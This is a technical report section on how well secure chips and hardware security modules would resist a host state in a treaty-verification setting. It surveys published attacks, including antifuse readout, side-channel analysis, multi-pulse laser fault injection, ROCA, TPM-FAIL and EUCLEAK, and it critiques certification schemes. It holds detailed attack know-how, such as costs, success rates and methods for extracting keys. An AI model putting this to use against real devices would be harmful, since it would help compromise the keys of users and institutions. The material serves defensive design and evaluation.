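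An antifuse stores a bit by breaking down a thin insulator so that it permanently conducts current. Factories can add antifuses without extra masks, so designers often use them for keys. Physical attacks can read antifuses, although suppliers have advertised this as almost impossible. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the security company IOActive (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, 2025) read the antifuses in an RP2350, a general-purpose microcontroller that Raspberry Pi designed and TSMC makes at 40 nm. They exposed the memory and scanned it with an ion beam, which made programmed cells look brighter than blank ones.

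Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to work out the method on test chips, then one to two days per target. A university laboratory rents out a suitable machine for about $200 an hour, so two eight-hour days would cost about $3,200, or two to three times as much with a trained operator.

The scan is limited because it merges cells in pairs, and a pair looks bright if either cell holds a 1. An attacker can read the key directly if one cell in each pair is blank. But if both cells hold random key bits, a 128-bit key still has about 76 bits of uncertainty on average, before the attacker uses the error-correction data stored beside it.

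Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* suggests storing each bit as either 01 or 10, since both pairs look equally bright. In case someone learns to tell the pairs apart, it also suggests computing the key as the hash of a much larger block. With 4,000 bits to read and 99.9% accuracy on each, an attacker would read the whole block correctly only about 2% of the time, and a single wrong bit gives a useless hash. The attacker could still reread doubtful cells, so this makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

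The result matters for any 40 nm module without embedded flash, because one-time fuses are the obvious place to store its permanent key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) instead recommends a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences each time the chip starts. A switched-off chip then contains no key to photograph. While the chip runs, however, the key exists in its circuits, and an attacker might still extract it with needles or side-channel measurements.

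Another alternative is battery-backed memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. An attacker then has to open the chip without interrupting its power. The Cambridge talk lists this as also having been done, on a battery-powered chip in 2018.

### Side-channel attacks and masking

Attackers look for a secret in a chip's power use by recording a power trace for each of many operations and averaging the traces to reduce random noise. The noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of traces, so seeing a difference one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many traces.

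Masking forces attackers to combine measurements of all the random shares of a secret, which multiplies the noise. As a rule of thumb, if an unprotected circuit reveals its key after *N* noisy traces, a circuit with *d* shares reveals it after about *Nᵈ*, provided that each share leaks separately. If *N* is 1,000, an attacker needs about a million traces for two shares and about a billion for three.

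The time needed to collect a billion traces depends on how often the module uses its key. A module that signs one report a second would take 32 years. An AES circuit that runs at 200 MHz and encrypts a block every ten cycles would take 50 seconds, although the attacker's equipment might not record every block. A module that encrypts traffic should therefore change its key often.

Attackers have recovered signing keys from certified chips through side channels, including timing in the TPM-FAIL attack and electromagnetic emissions in EUCLEAK. Some evidence from a 40 nm chip, Raspberry Pi's RP2350, is encouraging. In July 2025 the company offered a prize for a side-channel attack on the chip's AES implementation, which combines masking with random reordering of operations. According to *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), nobody had won almost six months later. The company then switched off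 the reordering to test the masking alone, kept the prize at $20,000 and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. In its own tests, it could tell a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but could not significantly narrow down an unknown key. An unclaimed prize of that size is weak evidence about what a state laboratory could do.

### Fault injection

A disturbance at the right moment can make a processor skip an instruction or read a wrong value. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* describes four ways to cause one: a dip or spike in the supply voltage, a false clock signal, an electromagnetic pulse, and a laser. Lasers are the most precise, and because silicon is transparent to infrared light, the beam can enter through the back of the chip, where there is no metal shield. The equipment has also become cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based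 processor hacking* gives prices of up to $150,000 for a commercial laser station, $10,000 for a simpler one that still works, and about $500 for an open-source design.

Secure chips use several defences against faults:

- They generate their own clock and regulate their own voltage, so an attacker cannot easily disturb either from the pins.
- Sensors stop the chip when light, voltage or temperature is outside the expected range.
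- Duplicated processors check each other's results.
- Software repeats important checks, with random delays that make it hard to time a pulse.

Ledger Donjon's work on three versions of one Microchip chip shows how much protection such defences give when the maker can change only the firmware. The original ATECC508A had a shield, its own clock and voltage regulator, and encrypted memory, but its data sheet did not mention light sensors. Hériveaux fired 343,617 laser pulses at it in a day-long automated campaign. The chip returned data 1,546 times, but never the secret, because some pulses had made it overwrite the secret with a new key it had generated. After adjusting the laser's timing and position, Hériveaux extracted the secret from a fresh chip in less than two minutes. Finding the weakness had taken less than a month, and the laser had destroyed two chips.

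Microchip's next version, the ATECC608A, read and checked everything twice. If an attacker has to defeat *n* checks and each fault succeeds with probability *p*, the whole attempt succeeds with probability

*P = pⁿ*

If each fault succeeds 5% of the time, an attack that needs four faults works once in 160,000 attempts, and the attacker may well destroy the chip first. But Hériveaux (2021), in *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections*, raised the success rate of each fault above 90%, and a four-fault attack then worked in 79.8% of attempts. That attack returned the data encrypted, but a two-fault version returned it in readable form in 93.7% of attempts. Extra checks therefore help only while each fault is unreliable. Random delays matter because they help keep the success rate of each fault low.

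One of the chip's safety features helped the attack. The chip runs a self-test on waking and reports an error if its settings look corrupted, so Hériveaux could tell exactly when a pulse had hit the memory. Hériveaux thinks light sensors are probably the best defence against lasers, and suggests that a chip should permanently disable itself when it detects tampering, which would make searching for weaknesses much harder.

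The third version, the ATECC608B, added random delays and up to eight checks. Hériveaux (2022) defeated all eight in *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*, but the chip returned incorrect data. An attack on other commands then recovered secrets from three hardware wallets. Microchip had changed only the firmware each time, but the underlying weakness was in the memory circuit. A treaty module with a similar flaw might need new chips, which the parties would have to inspect again.

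The DS28C36, an authentication chip from Analog Devices, withstood single laser pulses for several weeks. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux then compared 200,000 power traces, half recorded before they protected a memory page and half after. The traces differed at two moments, when the chip was checking the protection setting. Two laser pulses at those moments exposed the protected pages 99% of the time, and they say the attack can be repeated within a day. It did not work on the pages reserved for P-256 private keys, for which the chip returned a fixed value that they could not identify.

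The chip had no random delays, and Abdellatif (2023) concludes that double checks are not enough without them. Abdellatif also advises splitting secrets between different chips, so an attacker must defeat each one.

*Breaking Black Box Crypto-Devices Using Laser Fault Injection* (2021) reports extracting the full secret key from the reserved storage of another Microchip authentication chip, the ATAES132A, despite the chip's advertised tamper detection.

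The chips in these laser attacks are simpler than the card chips that hold EAL6+ certificates. Hériveaux knew of no public certificate for the ATECC508A's resistance to attack, and rated certified secure elements as more secure. Less public evidence exists about the certified chips, partly because makers often require a non-disclosure agreement, so the lack of published laser attacks on a particular card chip is only weak evidence that it would survive one.

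### The RP2350 contest

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the one-time-programmable memory of its RP2350 chip. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries, including IOActive's antifuse readout, and paid the full prize for each. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired separately, found a fifth attack.

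The RP2350 is not a secure element, but it does have some of the same defences. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, list voltage-glitch detectors, random delays and a coprocessor that double-checks important values. The four fault attacks got around them in different ways:

- Aedan Cullen disturbed the power supply of the fuse memory. The chip then read a fixed test value in place of its security settings and switched a disabled debugging port back on.
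- Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to make the chip run unsigned code. The detectors were tuned for a 150 MHz clock, but this part of the start-up software ran on a slower one.
- Kévin Courdesses built a low-cost laser system and made the chip check the signature of one piece of software while it ran another.
- Hextree used electromagnetic pulses, which affect a small area, while the detectors measure only at certain points on the chip.

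Muench said the work took several months, with many dead ends. Even so, Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults and the cost of a laser attack. Later revisions of the chip fixed all four fault attacks, but Muench and colleagues list no fix for the antifuse readout.

The contest shows that individuals with small budgets can break a 40 nm chip that has sensible but limited defences. It does not show how well a 40 nm secure element with a shield, light sensors and duplicated processors would have resisted attack. None of these attacks isolates the effect of transistor size, because nobody tried the same attack on the same design at two nodes.

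| Chip | Node | Equipment | Time | Samples destroyed | What the attackers obtained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon SLE 66 CL PE | Unconfirmed | Electron microscope, probing needles | 6–9 months | "Many" used | Stored data, including keys | Wilson, CBS News |
| Microchip ATECC508A | Unconfirmed | Laser | Under a month; then under 2 minutes on a prepared chip | 2 in the laser campaigns | A secret data slot | Hériveaux |
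| Microchip ATECC608A | Unconfirmed | Laser, possibly under $10,000 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | The same data slot | Hériveaux |
| Microchip ATECC608B | Unconfirmed | Two laser sources | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Secrets from three wallets | Hériveaux |
| Analog Devices DS28C36 | Unconfirmed | Laser | Several weeks of failures; repeatable within a day | Unconfirmed | Protected pages, but no P-256 private keys | Abdellatif and Hériveaux |
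| RP2350, fault attacks | 40 nm | Voltage, electromagnetic or laser equipment | Several months for one of the four | Unconfirmed | Secret from the fuse memory | Raspberry Pi |
| RP2350, antifuse readout | 40 nm | Ion beam, about $200 an hour | 1–2 weeks; then 1–2 days per chip | Every chip read | Fuse contents, merged in pairs | Zonenberg and colleagues |

### Enclosures with a battery

Most of these attacks require the attacker to get within millimetres of the chip. HSM makers try to prevent that with a sealed enclosure around the circuit board. *HSM Technology Today* describes a design in which a network of conductive tracks runs through a block of epoxy resin. The device monitors the current in the tracks and erases its memory if a drill or blade changes the current.

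A device must finish erasing its keys before an attacker reaches them, even when it is unplugged. HSMs therefore usually keep their main key in battery-powered static memory. Cutting the power clears this memory almost at once, whereas flash needs time and energy to erase.

Static memory holds its contents longer when it is very cold, so an attacker might freeze the device before breaking in. Strong X-rays can also make the contents persist. To prevent both attacks, the best-protected HSMs have temperature and radiation sensors as well as voltage sensors, and erase their keys when a reading is out of range.

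IBM's 4758, a card from the late 1990s, combined a mesh, battery-backed memory and these sensors, and IBM still uses the same basic arrangement in current models such as the 4770. In the best-known attack on the 4758, in 2001, researchers at the University of Cambridge extracted keys through a flaw in its banking software, without touching the enclosure. A treaty module would need software as carefully designed as its enclosure, because a mesh cannot stop a device from releasing a key in response to a valid-looking command.

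Little else has been published about these enclosures. High-end HSMs are expensive, so few independent researchers can afford to destroy several of them, and intelligence agencies do not publish their results.

### Battery-free and rotating enclosures

Batteries are a problem for a device that has to work for years in another country, because the device loses its keys when the battery runs down. Getting too cold during shipping can also set off the tamper sensors.

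*B-TREPID* (2018) proposes an envelope that needs no battery, and *Secure physical enclosures from covers with tamper resistance* applies the idea to a cover made from ordinary flexible circuit board. A fine mesh of electrodes surrounds the protected chips. When the device starts, it checks the mesh for broken or touching wires. It then measures the capacitance between the electrodes, which differs slightly from one cover to the next, and turns the measurements into a key that decrypts the data inside. Drilling through the cover changes the capacitances, even if the device is off at the time, so the device derives the wrong key when it next starts and the data stays encrypted.

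Measurements also vary with temperature and electrical noise, so the device needs error correction to get the same key every time. But error correction can also correct the change made by a small drill hole, leaving the key intact. Maringer and Hiller, in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculated how much measurement data is needed to resolve this conflict. In one practical case, 128-bit security takes at least 459 measuring cells at three bits each. The total is 1,377 raw bits, or almost 11 for every bit of security. They assume that the barrier blocks electromagnetic and optical measurements and that an attacker can measure power use only for the whole circuit board. Designers of a treaty module would have to test both assumptions against what a state laboratory can do.

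Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can’t Touch This*, take a mechanical approach. They start with a coarse mesh that an attacker could easily bypass if it stood still, and spin it around the device. To work on the mesh, the attacker has to stop it or move with it. An accelerometer on the mesh detects any change in speed, because the acceleration at radius *r* is

*a = (2πf)²·r*

where *f* is the number of turns per second. At 1,000 turns a minute and a radius of 10 cm, the acceleration is about 112 times gravity. If the mesh slows by 10%, the reading drops by 19%, or about 21 times gravity, which a cheap sensor can easily detect.

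Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype from commercial circuit boards and a car accelerometer and found that it provided useful security. They argue that any university electronics laboratory could build a device about as secure as a commercial HSM this way. This may be the main attraction for rival states, since each could make its own enclosure and understand the other's without a special supplier. The motor is an extra part that can fail, although the designers expect it to last, as computer fans and hard disks do. But the designers' own tests of a prototype offer much less evidence than decades of HSM use.

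### A thief and a host state

A bank card's security is adequate if breaking it costs more than a thief can gain. Each card has its own key, and the bank can cancel a stolen card. Anagnostopoulos says the aim is to reduce risk to an acceptable level rather than to make the chip impenetrable. He also notes that hardware attacks often use up many identical chips, which can be hard to obtain.

Few of these limits apply to a host state, which would have hundreds or thousands of modules to work on. At $3,200 a chip, reading the antifuses of 1,000 modules would cost $3.2 million. The host state would also know far more than Ledger Donjon did, because treaty partners would probably insist on seeing the module's firmware and circuit design before trusting it. Hériveaux had no access to the ATECC508A's firmware and wrote that access would have been a significant advantage.

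Attacks that read memory under a microscope destroy the chip. A thief can discard the card after extracting its key, but a host state has to put back a module that works and passes inspection. It would need a convincing replica containing the stolen key, or an attack that leaves the original intact.

Bellemare writes about cryptocurrency networks but assumes an opponent much like a host state, with physical access and unlimited skill and resources. He notes that today's commercial secure processing environments for cloud computers exclude physical attacks from their security claims. He proposes combining physically unclonable functions (PUFs), masking, redundant circuits and microscope checks against an open design. The proposal is a research agenda, and Bellemare says the security limits of PUFs need more study.

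### Inspection, replacement, separate keys and erasure

Treaty partners can compensate for some of these weaknesses through how they use the modules. The simplest measure is to give every module its own key, so that breaking one does not compromise the rest. A practised laboratory that could open a module, copy its key and restore the module without visible damage 90% of the time would have a 59% chance of succeeding with all of five modules, but only a 0.5% chance with all of fifty. Separate keys therefore help most when a state would have to falsify many modules to hide anything important, and very little when one module at a gateway covers a whole data centre.

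Inspectors could also take away randomly chosen modules, replace them with new ones and dismantle the old ones at home. If the host state has tampered with 5% of a large number of modules, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one tampered module. Sampling works only if tampering leaves a mark. Muench, Cullen and colleagues note in *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) that some of the RP2350 attacks require irreversible changes to the chip, but Muench's voltage attack and Hextree's electromagnetic attack do not. Inspectors might find nothing wrong with the chip afterwards, so the enclosure would have to record that someone had reached it.

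Replacing a module with an identical one each year does not stop an attack that takes two days. An attacker may need months to learn the design, but can do that beforehand on spare samples. A new design would force the attacker to start again, at least in part, although experience with one design can carry over to the next, as it did across the three Microchip versions. A cheaper measure is for the module to generate a new key during each inspection, while inspectors are present to record the public half. A key stolen earlier would then be useless for later reports, unless the attacker had also altered the module.

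Erasure makes a failed attack visible. Once an enclosure has wiped a module's only copy of its key, the module can no longer sign and the host state cannot restore the key, so inspectors will notice at the next report. However, a flat battery also erases the key. If 2% of 1,000 modules fail by accident each year, inspectors will see about 20 dead modules, and a host state could hide a few failed attacks among them. The treaty would therefore have to require the host state to hand over every dead module for examination. It would also have to set a failure rate above which inspectors can investigate further.

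The parties could also hold a contest like the RP2350 one before they install anything. Raspberry Pi learned of four attacks for $80,000 in prizes, which would be a trivial cost for a treaty. Tests by the two states' own laboratories would not be enough, because a state that finds a weakness has a reason to keep it secret for later use. The states should also pay outside researchers to report weaknesses, as Raspberry Pi did, and choose researchers who gain more from publishing a flaw than from hiding it.

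## What Common Criteria and FIPS certificates prove, and to whom

Raspberry Pi tested its chip by paying strangers to attack it, but makers of card chips and TPMs mostly rely on certificates. A certificate for a card chip usually means that a laboratory spent about three months attacking one version of the chip and found no attack easy enough to fail it. That is good evidence that the chip can resist thieves, but weaker evidence that it can resist a host state. Laboratories have also certified chips with serious flaws, in one case for 14 years.

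### An evaluation from start to finish

A Common Criteria evaluation starts from a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for a class of products. The profile for card chips is PP-0084, and its second version is *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025), from the trade association Eurosmart. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and the card company Thales sponsored the profile, according to Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026), so companies that sell secure chips helped write the requirements those chips are evaluated against.

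The profile requires a chip to protect its memory and run its software correctly. The threats it covers include induced errors, side-channel leaks, probing and misuse of the factory's test functions. It assumes that nobody can control the chip's surroundings once the chip is in use, which fits a module in a host state's data centre. BSI (2026), which certified the profile, notes that the evaluation did not cover cryptographic strength, so makers have to choose strong algorithms themselves. The Trusted Computing Group's separate profile for TPMs requires resistance to attackers with moderate capability (AVA_VAN.4).

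The maker then writes a security target, which applies the profile to one product. The security target lists the exact hardware versions, firmware and software libraries under evaluation, and the certificate covers only those.

Next, a licensed laboratory studies the design documents and source code and attacks samples of the chip. Testing a new chip should take about three person-months, according to ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which sets out the European rules for scoring attacks. To save time, the maker can supply samples with known keys or with some protections switched off. Outside researchers often take longer. Tarnovsky spent six to nine months on one Infineon chip, and *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes two years of work, with long pauses, on one Infineon signing routine.

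Auditors also visit the sites where the company designs and makes the chip. ENISA counts a subcontractor that makes the masks as part of the developer, so the audits cover its site too. These audits are a useful precedent for treaty inspections of a production line, but they check whether outsiders could steal or alter the design. A treaty partner would worry more about changes made by the maker itself.

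A national certification body, such as the BSI in Germany, supervises the laboratory and settles disagreements between the laboratory and the maker about how hard an attack is. The BSI's certificates expressly give no warranty.

Attacks improve, so a certificate loses value with age. Eurosmart (2022) describes how makers renew their certificates several times during a product's life. BSI (2025) certified one family of Infineon chips for the eighth time, with the certificate valid until August 2030. Under the European rules, a laboratory can also reassess an unchanged product to check whether new attacks undermine its certificate.

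### EAL numbers and AVA_VAN.5

The EAL number mainly describes how much design evidence the laboratory examined and how rigorous that evidence was. Each level also includes a minimum vulnerability analysis, and makers can choose a more demanding one without moving to a higher EAL.

| Level | Main addition to the evidence | Attackers considered by default |
|---|---|---|
| EAL4 | Detailed design and a sample of the source code or circuit description | Enhanced-basic (AVA_VAN.3) |
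| EAL5 | Design descriptions in a structured notation, and a well-organised internal design | Moderate (AVA_VAN.4) |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of the security rules, and the complete source code or circuit description | High (AVA_VAN.5) |
| EAL7 | A mathematical specification and high-level design, with proof that they match | High (AVA_VAN.5) |

A chip at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 therefore has to resist the same attackers as a chip at EAL7. European rules for identity documents set EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 as the minimum, and Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) calls AVA_VAN.5 the key component. A treaty partner should look for AVA_VAN.5 first. The extra evidence at EAL6 and EAL7 can rule out some design errors, but a mathematical model of who may read which memory does not cover a signing circuit that leaks its key through electromagnetic emissions.

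A finished card combines products from several companies, so its evaluation builds on an earlier evaluation of the chip. The chipmaker's laboratory writes a confidential report for the laboratory that tests the complete card. The second laboratory attacks the combination and checks that the card's software follows the chipmaker's security instructions, but it does not repeat the chip evaluation. This saves months of work, but a flaw in a certified chip or its library can pass into every card built on it. A treaty module would have at least three layers (chip, firmware and enclosure), and each side would have to accept the evaluation of all three.

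The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) sets out the separate scoring method that European laboratories use for enclosures. Its factors include how long an attacker has access to the device, which could be years for a host state.

### FIPS 140-3

Most HSM buyers ask for a FIPS 140-3 certificate. The US and Canadian governments issue it after an accredited laboratory checks the module against a list of requirements.

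| Level | Physical protection required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as seals or an opaque coating |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with key erasure when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Tamper detection on all sides, with key erasure, and protection against extreme voltage and temperature and against fault injection |

A module's overall FIPS level is the lowest level it reached in any area, so the ST33KTPM is level 2 overall although it reached level 3 for physical security.

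FIPS levels specify which defences a module must have, while AVA_VAN levels are estimates of how hard the module is to break. A FIPS certificate is weak evidence of resistance to side-channel attacks, because when FIPS 140-3 took effect, NIST had not set any side-channel test that a module had to pass. A certificate may also cover only part of a module. IBM's 4758 had a level 4 certificate under an earlier version of the standard, but it covered only the hardware and start-up code, and the Cambridge attack exploited the banking software.

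For a treaty module, level 4 would be a sensible minimum for the enclosure and AVA_VAN.5 for the chip inside.

### How laboratories score an attack

Laboratories rate the difficulty of each attack on a card chip in points, scoring the work of finding the attack separately from that of repeating it on another chip. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, notes that the general Common Criteria method combines the two phases and uses different rating tables and values. Version 2 of the card rules has applied since December 2025, according to ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024).

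The table applies these rules to two attacks. EUCLEAK extracts a signing key by measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions, and the antifuse readout is IOActive's ion-beam scan of the RP2350. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for finding the attack and the second for repeating it. The scores are estimates, not official ratings.

| Factor | Points for finding | Points for repeating | EUCLEAK | Antifuse readout |
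|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 6 | 0 to 10 | 6 + 3 | 3 + 4 |
| Expertise | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 | 5 + 2 | 5 + 4 |
| Inside knowledge of the design | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of chips needed | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 to 7 | 0 to 8 | 3 + 4 | 5 + 6 |
| Special test samples | 0 to 9 | Not allowed | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0 to 41** | **0 to 35** | **25** | **27** |

Roche needed more than four months (6 points), an expert (5) and equipment costing €10,000 to €200,000 (3). He also experimented with known keys on a similar card on open sale, which adds 2 points for special samples. Repeating the attack takes at most about a day (3), someone who can follow instructions (2) and the same equipment (4).

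A chip's rating depends on the lowest-scoring attack on it:

- 0 to 15 points: no rating
- 16 to 20: basic
- 21 to 24: enhanced-basic
- 25 to 30: moderate
- 31 or more: high

A chip meets AVA_VAN.5 only if no practical attack on it scores below 31 points. EUCLEAK scores 25. It would still score only 30 under the most demanding plausible assumptions, which are that the attack needs several kinds of expert and that repeating it takes an expert up to a week. By this estimate, the affected chips never met AVA_VAN.5, although they were certified as meeting it.

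Equipment scores depend on the purchase price. An ion-beam machine costs more than €200,000, so it earns the higher score even though attackers can rent one by the hour. The rules let a laboratory take rental into account, which would lower the antifuse readout's score from 27 points to 23.

### Whether a state exceeds "high"

"High" begins at 31 points and has no upper limit, though the largest numbers in the table add up to 76. The certificate therefore doesn't show whether a chip could be broken by an attack worth 32 points or would resist every attack worth up to 70.

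A state easily has the resources for an attack that scores more than 31 points. Suppose it spends over four months on the work (6 points), employs several kinds of expert (7) and uses several machines that cost more than €200,000 each (7). If its staff then need up to a week (4), the same experts (6) and the same machines (8) to attack each further module, the total is 38. A chip that a national laboratory could break this way would still pass AVA_VAN.5.

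Some of the points also depend on obstacles that a treaty would remove. An attack gets 6 extra points if finding it requires closely guarded design information. If the treaty partners published the design so that both sides could inspect it, those points would disappear, and a chip whose easiest attack scored 34 would drop to 28 and fail, even though its design was no weaker. The partners should therefore have the module evaluated as an open design from the start, as Fraunhofer did with the OpenTitan chip.

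The rules on samples cause a similar problem. Laboratories treat an attack as impractical if it needs too many chips, and the limit depends on how many the maker plans to produce. For *n* chips, the limit for finding an attack is 2,000 or

*n ÷ (1 + (log₁₀ n)²)*

whichever is lower. For repeating the attack, the cap is 500 and the logarithm is cubed. If a treaty needed 1,000 modules, the limits would be 100 chips and 35. That makes sense for a thief who has to buy or steal cards, but a host state might have all 1,000 modules in its own buildings.

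ENISA also suggests treating attacks as impractical if they take longer than about three to five years, because card issuers replace their cards by then. Treaty partners would have to replace modules on a similar schedule or use a longer limit.

### Three flaws that evaluators missed

**ROCA (2017).** An RSA key is secure only if nobody can work out the two primes behind it. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), found that an Infineon software library built every prime in the form

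*p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)*

where *M* is a fixed product of small primes and *k* and *a* are random. The formula saves time because it never produces a number divisible by any of those small primes. For a 2,048-bit key, however, it can produce only about 2³⁰⁸ different primes, out of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of that length.

Trying all 2³⁰⁸ possibilities would still be impossible, but an attacker who knows enough about a prime's remainder can calculate the prime. Nemec and colleagues needed at most about 20 billion guesses at roughly 0.2 seconds each, which is about 140 years on one processor core or 50 days on 1,000 cores. They estimated the cost at $20,000 to $40,000 a key. The attacker needs only the public key, not physical access to the chip.

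The flaw had existed since at least 2012 and affected products certified at EAL5+ and under FIPS 140-2. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

In TPM-FAIL (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues timed signatures from TPMs in ordinary computers. An STMicroelectronics TPM with an EAL4+ certificate signed slightly faster when *k*, the secret random number generated for each signature, began with zeros. Each fast signature revealed a few bits of its *k*, and by combining many they calculated the private key. They needed fewer than 40,000 signatures, which would take 17 to 45 minutes at 15 to 40 a second. For an Intel TPM that runs as firmware, they needed only about 1,300. They also recovered a key over a network by timing 45,000 connections to a server.

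EUCLEAK (2024) describes an attack on Infineon's cryptographic library. Near the end of an elliptic-curve signature, the chip calculates *k⁻¹*, the inverse of a secret number *k*. Infineon's library did this with a version of Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions whose durations depend on the numbers involved. The library multiplied *k* by a random mask to hide it, but the mask was short enough for an attacker to try every value. An attacker who knows *k* can calculate the private key from a single signature.

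Roche extracted keys from a YubiKey, a USB device for logging in to websites, and from a Feitian smart card. The measurements took a few minutes, although the attacker first had to open the YubiKey's plastic case. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used an oscilloscope that cost about another €30,000, but thinks the attack would work without it.

The flaw had existed for 14 years and passed through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. Roche suspects that it affected every Infineon security chip that used the company's own library. Those chips span four process nodes:

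| Node | Chip models | Certifications |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 11 | 41 |
| 65 nm | 3 | 19 |
| 40 nm | 4 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1 | 1 |

Roche demonstrated the full attack only on 90 nm chips and found strong signs of the same leak in two newer products, including a TPM. Still, the list shows that the node matters little for this kind of flaw, because the same library was used on successive nodes. From public certification documents, Roche places Infineon's SLB 9670 TPM in the 90 nm family. It produces 15 signatures a second, about as fast as NXP's 90 nm card.

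| Flaw | Certificate | What an attacker needs | Time undetected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | EAL5+, FIPS 140-2 | A public key and $20,000 to $40,000 of computing for 2,048 bits | At least 5 years | Nemec and colleagues |
| TPM-FAIL | EAL4+ (STMicroelectronics TPM) | Timings of up to 40,000 signatures | Unconfirmed | Moghimi and colleagues |
| EUCLEAK | Up to EAL6+ with AVA_VAN.5 | A few minutes beside the chip and about €10,000 of equipment | 14 years | Roche |

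ROCA, TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK were all flaws in how chips carried out cryptography, and attackers could exploit them without cutting into a chip. A host state could use ROCA or TPM-FAIL without opening the module's enclosure. EUCLEAK requires a probe close to the chip, so an intact enclosure would probably stop it.

### What certificates and reassessment can catch

Defenders of certification can reply that a certificate covers only resistance to attacks known at the time. EUCLEAK fits this defense well. As far as Roche knows, nobody had previously shown that this version of Euclid's algorithm leaks information an attacker can use, and some cryptographers had recommended it as the safer choice. ENISA's rules encourage laboratories to look for new attacks, but three person-months leave little time for original research.

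The reply is less convincing for ROCA, because the laboratories could see how the library generated primes, and mathematicians had known the main technique behind the attack since the 1990s. TPM-FAIL is also hard to excuse, since timing attacks on signatures were well known by 2019.

All 80 evaluations missed the EUCLEAK flaw. If each had had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. More likely, each evaluation had almost no chance, because the laboratories used similar methods and relied on earlier results for the same library. Treaty partners would learn more from evaluations by two laboratories that use different methods than from ten renewals at the same laboratory.

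Reassessment did work once the flaw was known. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that the BSI issued new certificates for three Infineon TPM products with corrected software. But Roche notes that owners usually can't update the cryptographic library in a chip already in use, so most affected devices will keep the flaw until someone replaces them. Some products were not affected because they used a different library. The BSI told heise online that official documents in the German market do not combine Infineon's chips with its library (*Yubikey cloning attack*).

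University researchers or a small security company found and reported each of the three flaws. A state laboratory that discovered a similar flaw could keep it secret, and then nothing would prompt a reassessment.

### Who accepts whose certificate

About 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which they accept one another's certificates. For most products, this covers only requirements up to EAL2, which is far below the level of a card chip. For example, BSI (2026) certified a family of Infineon card chips at EAL5 with AVA_VAN.5, but other members have to recognise that certificate only up to EAL2.

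European countries go further under the SOG-IS agreement, which covers certificates up to EAL4, and higher levels for a few kinds of product, including smart cards. Its members agreed to this partly because their certification bodies and laboratories meet regularly to agree on how to rate attacks.

The EU is replacing SOG-IS with its own scheme, EUCC, whose certificates are valid in every member state. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended EUCC's provisions on product series and on keeping certificates up to date. In January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the law behind EUCC and adding rules on supply-chain security, according to its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

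China and Russia are outside both agreements. Each has adopted a national version of the Common Criteria text but runs its own laboratories and certification. Their governments also approve cryptographic products separately. A Chinese company can still apply for a European certificate, as Goodix did, but this doesn't oblige the Chinese and European governments to accept each other's certificates.

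Allies such as Germany and the United States formally accept each other's results only up to EAL2, so rival states are unlikely to accept AVA_VAN.5 results on trust. Much of the evidence is confidential, which leaves outsiders relying on the laboratory's judgement. Treaty partners would need access to that evidence.

### National algorithms and the curve seeds

Rivals may not agree on which cryptography to use. China's own standards include SM2 for elliptic-curve signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. Russia's GOST standards include a signature scheme, the Streebog hash function and the Kuznyechik and Magma ciphers. A FIPS certificate requires algorithms that the US government has approved, and it has approved none of these.

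A module could support two sets of algorithms without much trouble. Like SHA-256, SM3 processes 512 bits in 64 rounds, so both would reach 1.6 Gbit/s at 200 MHz and one round per cycle. SM4 needs 32 rounds per 128-bit block, so it would reach 0.8 Gbit/s, compared with 2.56 Gbit/s for AES-128. The SHA-256 circuit that Guo and colleagues built takes up about 0.17 mm² at 130 nm, and an SM3 circuit should be similar.

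Using both sets together could also let each state rely on its own algorithms even if it suspected the other's. If the module publishes a SHA-256 hash and an SM3 hash of the same log, a cheat would have to find a second log that matches both. If it signs every report with both P-256 and SM2, a forger would have to break both schemes. However, there would be twice as many keys to protect and more code to evaluate.

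Similar suspicions arose earlier about the US standard curves, including P-256. Each curve depends on a constant calculated from a 160-bit "seed". The National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 and did not explain them. Critics worried that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

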